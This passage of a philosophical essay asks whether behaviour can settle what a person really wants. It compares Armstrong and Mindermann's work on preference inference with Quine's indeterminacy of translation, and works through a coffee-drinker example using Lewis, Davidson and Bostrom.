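Bridging assumptions look much like the background assumptions that Duhem found in every scientific test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of his examples. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, while the theory that light is a wave implied the opposite. The physicist Léon Foucault found that light travels faster in air. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle theory, because the error might have been in physicists' assumptions about how water affects the particles.

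We face the same difficulty when someone says they don't want coffee and then drinks it. Either they aren't being truthful, they don't know what they want, or they aren't doing what they want, and the conflict alone doesn't show which. Quine went further than Duhem and argued that we could keep any belief if we were willing to change enough others. So if we dismissed evidence about values merely because it needs a bridging assumption, we would have to dismiss Foucault's experiment too. The objection to Armstrong and Mindermann is right to that extent.

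The comparison is weaker when we check the assumptions. A physicist who distrusts a speed-measuring device can test it on something whose speed other instruments have already measured. We can check parts of a bridging assumption in a similar way. For instance, we can ask the drinker how many cups they had yesterday and count the dirty ones. But this checks only whether they are honest about cups. To check whether they report their wants correctly, we need a case in which we already know what they want, and we know that only because of an earlier assumption about wants. For example, we assume the drinker wants the €5 because people usually want money.

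Scientists also gain confidence when independent methods agree, since they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. Suppose the drinker says they don't want coffee, reverses the choice when rested, presses the wrong button when tired, and has a brain in which tiredness weakens the concern about sleep. Pair (d) explains all of this, while many rival accounts would need a separate explanation for each finding. But the mirror image of (d), in which the drinker loves coffee, hates money and gets what they want only when tired, needs no more separate explanations than (d) does. Hardly anyone would believe this account, and the modest assumption that people usually like being paid is enough to exclude it.

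The methods may not agree. The coffee drinker might say at seven in the morning that they want the coffee, and at noon, after a nap, that they didn't really want it. If two instruments disagree about the speed of light, a physicist can look for a fault in one of them. But the drinker could be sincere both times, with a brain scan to match each remark, and we would still have to decide which remark should count.

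## Is there a fact about which explanation is right?

The coffee drinker who wants coffee at seven and disowns that desire at noon may have a real preference that we haven't found, or there may be none to find. Nobody knows how many cups of coffee people drank in Vienna on January 1, 1800, but there was a number. But if a man loses his hair over twenty years, there is probably no particular day on which he became bald, and a complete record of every hair wouldn't reveal one.

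Philosophers call the second kind of case *indeterminacy*. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* applies the term to incompatible accounts that fit all the same possible evidence when no fact makes one true and the other false. If there is such a fact, the evidence only underdetermines the choice.

### Quine's translator

Quine started the closest earlier dispute, which is about language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests this by pointing at various animals and asking "Gavagai?" A second translator guesses that the word refers to an attached part of a rabbit. Both guesses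 pass every test, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an attached rabbit part.

The translators can't settle the matter just by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because they first have to know which phrase means "is the same as". If the second translator takes that phrase to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", a "yes" fits both translations. A change in the meaning of one phrase makes up for a change in the other, just as a change in the planner can make up for a change in the reward function.

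In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) complained that readers had made too much of his rabbit example, and gave a broader argument. Suppose that physical theories A and B contradict each other but agree on every possible observation, and that we believe A. We then translate the work of a foreign physicist. We can match her reports of observations with ours, but both theories fit those reports, so we may be free to translate her as believing either.

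One translator might say, for example, that a physicist in Poincaré's disk believes in an infinite plane with a non-Euclidean geometry. Another could give different meanings to her words for "length" and "straight" and say that she believes in a flat disk on which rulers shrink. New measurements wouldn't help us choose between the translations, because both theories predict the same results, and asking her wouldn't either, because we would have to translate her answers. Quine thought that if both translations worked about equally well, we would use whichever one we happened to find first.

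### Chomsky's objection and Quine's answer

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that this was ordinary underdetermination. Many theories fit any set of data in physics too, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. McGinn similarly argues in *Determinacy of Translation* that our observations don't logically rule out that space follows Einstein's theory whenever we test it and Newton's the rest of the time, but that this is no reason to think space is indeterminate between the two. He finds indeterminacy even less credible in psychology, where people also have a first-person view of their own minds. That view helps less with the coffee drinker, whose view at seven conflicts with the one at noon.

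Quine replied that Chomsky had "missed" the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. He agreed that translation is underdetermined in the ordinary way, but claimed that the physical facts don't settle it either. The evidence doesn't force us to accept theory A, but once we accept it, we have a view about all the physical facts. Those facts settle the temperature of a cup of coffee, because temperature depends on how fast the molecules are moving. But someone who accepts A and knows the position of every particle could still translate the foreign physicist as believing either A or B. Quine held that nothing happens without some change in the smallest physical parts of the world, so if the physical facts don't make one translation correct, nothing does.

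*Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (1984) follows the argument to a point where each side assumes what the other denies. Quine's critics answer that there are facts about meaning and that linguists study them. His supporters reply that linguists rely on the notion of meaning that he questioned.

*Quine's Indeterminacy* (George 2014) explains why Quine was so confident. Quine thought "'gavagai' refers to rabbits" means only that pairing "gavagai" with "rabbit" is part of a translation that fits everything the speakers do. On this view, if two translations both fit, no further fact makes one right and the other wrong. If he had thought the sentence described a hidden relation between a word and some animals, he would have agreed that one answer could be true without our being able to find out.

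### Does Quine's answer work?

The philosopher Roger Gibson accused Quine of contradicting himself. Quine sometimes said that only one of two theories like A and B is true, and sometimes that both are. If only one is true, it is hard to see what makes the other false by Quine's standards, because he thought all evidence comes through the senses, and both theories fit every observation. If both are true, they are two descriptions of one world, and physics no longer differs from translation in the way he claimed.

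To make both theories true, Quine treated the conflicting words in B as different words with the same spelling, an idea he credited to the philosopher Donald Davidson. "Flat" would then mean something different in B than in A. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* argues in reply that B, as originally meant, still contradicts A, so it is false if A is true. This reply preserves Quine's distinction, but only by letting truth in physics go beyond all possible evidence. Chomsky could then ask why truth about meaning can't do the same.

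Another difficulty is what "no fact of the matter" means. The philosopher David Taylor reads Quine as saying that the two translations are physically equivalent, meaning that any arrangement of the world's particles is compatible with both or with neither. Taylor objects that Quine's arguments show at most that both translations fit how the speakers actually behave. If the speakers had behaved differently, one translation might have fitted and the other failed.

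### From translations to planners

Decompositions pass Taylor's test more easily than translations do, at least with respect to behavior. If the drinker had been disposed to choose differently on even one kind of morning, every decomposition of the actual policy would have been wrong.

But to be physically equivalent, two pairs must fit the same brains as well as the same behavior. Suppose that pair (c), on which the drinker acts on reflex, implies that nothing in the drinker's brain represents coffee as good or bad. Then some arrangements of particles fit (d) but not (c). If (c) only summarizes the policy, it fits every brain that (d) fits. Whether there is a fact about which pair is right therefore depends on what a claim about someone's wants means, as it did with Quine's claims about reference. Theorem 1 doesn't settle that, so Chomsky could accept the theorem and still hold that there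 is a fact.

Quine didn't expect brain science to help his translator. He was willing to look for a physical mechanism behind every genuine difference between mental states, but not behind every difference we can put into words. For example, tiredness might stop the drinker from acting on a concern about sleep, or it might make the drinker care less about sleep. If both descriptions fit every fact about the drinker's neurons, Quine would doubt that they describe different states of mind.

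Quine's reasons apply less well to wants than to words, however. Raatikainen (2005), in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, argues that Quine's thesis rests mainly on how we learn to speak. We hear other people talk, and they correct us. Since we can't read minds, meaning can't include anything that this public training doesn't supply. But babies want milk before anyone teaches them the word for it. Someone could therefore accept Quine's argument about meaning and still think there is a fact about whether the drinker wants coffee.

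Translation also has a counterpart to pair (b), in which the drinker always does the opposite of what they want. The philosopher Gerald Massey devised a translation that negates every sentence and treats every assertion as a denial. If we would normally describe someone as saying that it is raining, then on this translation they are denying that it isn't raining. On another of Massey's translations, people are lying whenever we would say they are telling the truth.

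Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, compares such translations to a theory that dropped objects fall upward, with "upward" redefined to mean downward. He adds that the members of a whole community are very unlikely to spend their time lying to one another. The comparison answers (b) well if reversing all the signs only changes our labels. The claim about lying relies on what people are like, and it works only if words such as "lying" are tied to physical facts. Bostrom thinks they are, and that assuming otherwise would be gratuitous.

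### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong's view is closer to Quine's. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he writes that an agent's having certain preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation we choose for some purpose. He adapts the idea from Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a program that plays the board game Go, but physics works better for planets.

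We can tell whether Dennett's stance is working by checking its predictions. Armstrong's *preference stance* is meant to find out what people want so that we can give it to them. Checking predictions doesn't help here, because all decompositions of a policy predict behavior equally well. Armstrong imagines an AI that has watched all the world's video feeds, predicts human behavior perfectly and still concludes that people are fully rational, and he says it "would not be wrong."

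He thinks we overlook this because our theory of mind makes some explanations feel simple. People once explained lightning by saying that Thor was angry. The sentence is short, but a program for an angry mind would be far longer than one for electromagnetism.

The essay was a reply to a commenter, Veedrac, who agreed that the numbers in a reward function are arbitrary but not that preferences are. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. If a scale gave hotter things lower numbers, a machine that maximized the number would cool everything down, but there would still be a fact about which of two cups was hotter. Veedrac thought it was just as much a fact that people prefer a happy life to one of pure agony. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would describe people as having any specific set of preferences. He thought it was enough for people to have preferences in a subjective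 sense, which we can define using our empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac replied that an observer who fully understood the mind would see that people really do like some things more than others.

Veedrac has the better case about agony. If there is a fact about how agony feels, then someone who says that people love it and avoid it by mistake hasn't understood what agony is. This still assumes that people don't want what feels terrible, but a safer assumption is hard to find. Feelings give less guidance about the coffee. The drinker may enjoy both the coffee and a good night's sleep, and neither feeling shows whether having the coffee was a mistake. So there could be a fact about which explanation is right for agony but not for the coffee.

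### Can rules of interpretation settle it?

Davidson, Quine's student, thought rival interpretations were harmless and compared them to temperature scales. Something at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and we only have to pick a scale and stick to it.

Some of Davidson's examples go further than a change of scale. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers someone who calls emeralds "blue". This person may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or may mean blue and be wrong. Davidson thought that no fact makes either interpretation the correct one. He relied on a *principle of charity*, by which we interpret people so that their behavior makes sense, usually by taking most of their beliefs to be true. Quine also came to favor translations that made foreigners agree with him. Raatikainen reports that this was why Quine no longer liked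 the argument about theories A and B when one of them is our own.

The philosopher David Lewis posed a problem even closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's. Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six principles for doing this. Under his principle of charity, Karl should mostly believe and want what he ought to in his circumstances. Another principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, and another requires him to say only what he considers very probably true. The rest require, for example, that his attitudes show in his behavior and stay the same whichever language we describe them in.

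We can try three of these principles on a coffee drinker who says "I'd rather not be having this" on tired mornings.

| Account of the drinker | Are the wants sensible? | Do they give reasons for the behavior? | Is the remark true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wants coffee only when tired, and never errs | Yes | Yes | No |
| (b) Wants coffee only when rested, and always errs | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| (c) Acts on reflex and wants nothing | No | No | No |
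| (d) Never wants coffee, but errs when tired | Yes | Only when rested | Yes |
| Always wants coffee, but errs when rested | Yes | Only when tired | No |

Account (d) does at least as well as (b), (c) and the last account in every column. Compared with (a), it does worse on reasons but better on truthfulness. The choice between (a) and (d) therefore depends on whether people are more likely to say false things about what they want or to act against what they want.

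Lewis expected his principles to leave some mild indeterminacy. He denied only that two radically different interpretations could both satisfy all six principles perfectly. He said such a case would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles. This makes his claim hard to refute, because he could answer any counterexample by looking for another principle. The coffee drinker isn't a counterexample, since none of the accounts fits perfectly.

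One way to defend such principles is to say that they are part of what "want" means. Someone who says people always want the opposite of what they pursue would then be misusing the word, like someone who talks about a married bachelor. On this view, (b) isn't a rival hypothesis, and what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption is partly a definition. This is an attractive way to rule out (b), but it doesn't decide between (a) and (d), because both use "want" normally.

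Bostrom regards charity as only a rule of thumb. He thinks we should attribute to people whatever beliefs they are psychologically likely to have, even unreasonable ones. This seems right for wants too, since people get stuck in bad habits. But we can't know which wants are psychologically likely until we have interpreted some people.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Behavioral economists study how people's choices depart from standard models of rationality. When they give advice, they often try to work out what someone would choose without making errors, and treat that as what the person really wants. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this practice assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside each error-prone person, and that psychology gives us no good reason to believe in one.

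Pair (d) can look like an example of this. It removes the effect of tiredness and treats what remains as the drinker's real preference. But the drinker's choices when rested also depend on habit, hunger, the smell from the kitchen and so on. If we removed all these influences, there might be no consistent preference left.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences aren't basic. They add that people may have no single scale for comparing some of those values. Someone torn between staying alert and sleeping well might have no settled preference about coffee until they think about it, but a reward function would still assign the coffee a number.

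Economists could reply that they can correct mistakes without assuming an inner agent. If someone orders regular coffee because they think it is decaf, we can say that they would have ordered something else if they had known, which is a claim about an ordinary person with one more piece of information. This reply is good for mistakes about facts but less convincing for tiredness, because we would first have to decide that the rested drinker's choices count for more than the tired drinker's.

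### Is a want an "ought"?

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the reward function as the "ought" in Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They seem to combine two steps, inferring what someone wants from what they do and then deciding what we ought to do about it. Hume's gap clearly affects the second step. If a man wants to hurt his neighbor, it doesn't follow that anyone should help him. But a detective can say that the man wants this, and be right or wrong about it, without approving.

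Tan and colleagues want an AI assistant to follow standards suited to its role instead of simply satisfying preferences, because the standard theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. On that view, someone who found the drinker's true reward function would still have to ask what an assistant should do with it.

It also doesn't follow that wants are "oughts" just because we can't deduce them from behavior. We can't tell from the hands of a sealed clock whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but there is still a fact about which one it uses.

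The comparison with Hume works better for mistakes. To choose (d) over (a), we have to say that the drinker chose wrongly on tired mornings, and "wrongly" implies a standard. The standard is the drinker's own, so we can use it without approving of what they want. But the drinker has conflicting motives, and we can't tell from a complete description of how those motives work which one sets the standard. We need a reward function both to explain what a person does and to identify their mistakes. Hume's gap is a problem for identifying mistakes, but not obviously for explaining behavior.

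### Why people agree about one another

People often agree about what someone wants, and that person often agrees too. The simplest explanation is that they have all noticed the same fact. Armstrong and Mindermann instead attribute the agreement to shared normative assumptions.

Agreement is strong evidence only if people reach their judgments independently. Suppose there is a fact about whether the drinker wants coffee, we start with even odds, and each of three judges is right 80 percent of the time. If they judge independently and all say that the drinker doesn't want it, the odds that they are right are (0.8/0.2)³, or 64 to 1. If they all inherited the same way of judging and therefore always agree, three verdicts are no more evidence than one, and the odds are 4 to 1.

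Evolution would have favored judgments about what other people want if they predicted behavior well, whether or not they were true. Our ancestors certainly benefited from predicting who would share food and who would attack. But someone who thought that everybody wanted the opposite of what we think they want, and always failed to get it, could have made the same predictions.

If our brains are alike, we can still learn about other people by imagining ourselves in their place, just as a mechanic can learn about one engine by opening another of the same model. This could tell us a lot about the forces that drive the coffee drinker. But it wouldn't tell us which of those forces is the real want and which is the error unless we had already answered that question in our own case.

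People don't always agree on the explanation, either. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behavior. The Americans tended to refer to a person's character, and the Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. An American might say the drinker has coffee because they lack willpower, while an Indian might say it's because their shift starts at six. Miller attributed the difference to cultural ideas about what a person is, rather than to differences in information or thinking ability. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the study as evidence that judging someone's rationality involves choices that the person's behavior doesn't determine.

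The study supports them to some extent, because we would expect such differences if people relied on assumptions from their own culture. But it doesn't show that there is no fact, since people have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth. Both explanations may also be correct, since an early shift makes willpower matter more. And nothing in the comparison suggests that either group thinks people generally want the opposite of what they pursue. The assumptions that rule out (b) may well be shared everywhere, even if those that decide between (a) and (d) are not.

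Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people give different answers about their own values when an interviewer changes the order of the questions. If someone says yes in one order and no in the other, at most one answer describes a lasting preference, and perhaps neither does.

### What if there is no fact?

If no fact makes (a) or (d) correct, the gap is in one sense worse than ordinary ignorance. Someone who doubts that the sun will rise can find out by waiting until morning, but waiting, brain scans and honest conversation could not reveal what the drinker really wants, because there would be no answer to find.

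The usual way of acting under uncertainty would fail as well. Suppose an assistant is 70 percent sure of (a) and 30 percent sure of (d) on a tired morning. Serving coffee has a regret of 0 under (a) and 1 under (d), and the reverse is true of withholding it. The expected regret is therefore 0.3 for serving and 0.7 for withholding, so the assistant should serve the coffee. But if neither account is true, the 70 percent is not the probability of anything. We can still calculate the regret under either reward function, but neither figure is what the drinker loses.

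In another sense, there would no longer be a gap, because an observer who knew the drinker's policy, brain and history would have missed nothing, just like someone with a complete record of the balding man's hair. An assistant that acted on (d) couldn't have identified the wrong wants, because there would be no fact about which wants were right.

It could still have made a bad choice. No fact determines the day a child becomes an adult, but people can give reasons why 18 is a better voting age than 8. Similarly, we could ask whether the drinker is later glad that the assistant hid the coffee, or whether an assistant should ever overrule someone about their own breakfast. Tan and colleagues want the people affected by AI systems to negotiate the standards those systems follow. Negotiation is a sensible way to make a decision when no fact about the drinker settles it, though it would be a strange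 way to discover such a fact.

The answer may differ from case to case. Bostrom concludes that the indeterminacy of translation is a matter of degree, and probably slight. Wants could be similar. There could be a clear fact about whether people want to be in agony, but none about whether a tired person wants one more cup of coffee. An assistant would then sometimes be ignorant of a fact and sometimes have to make a decision because there was no fact to find, and it couldn't tell which from the person's behavior.
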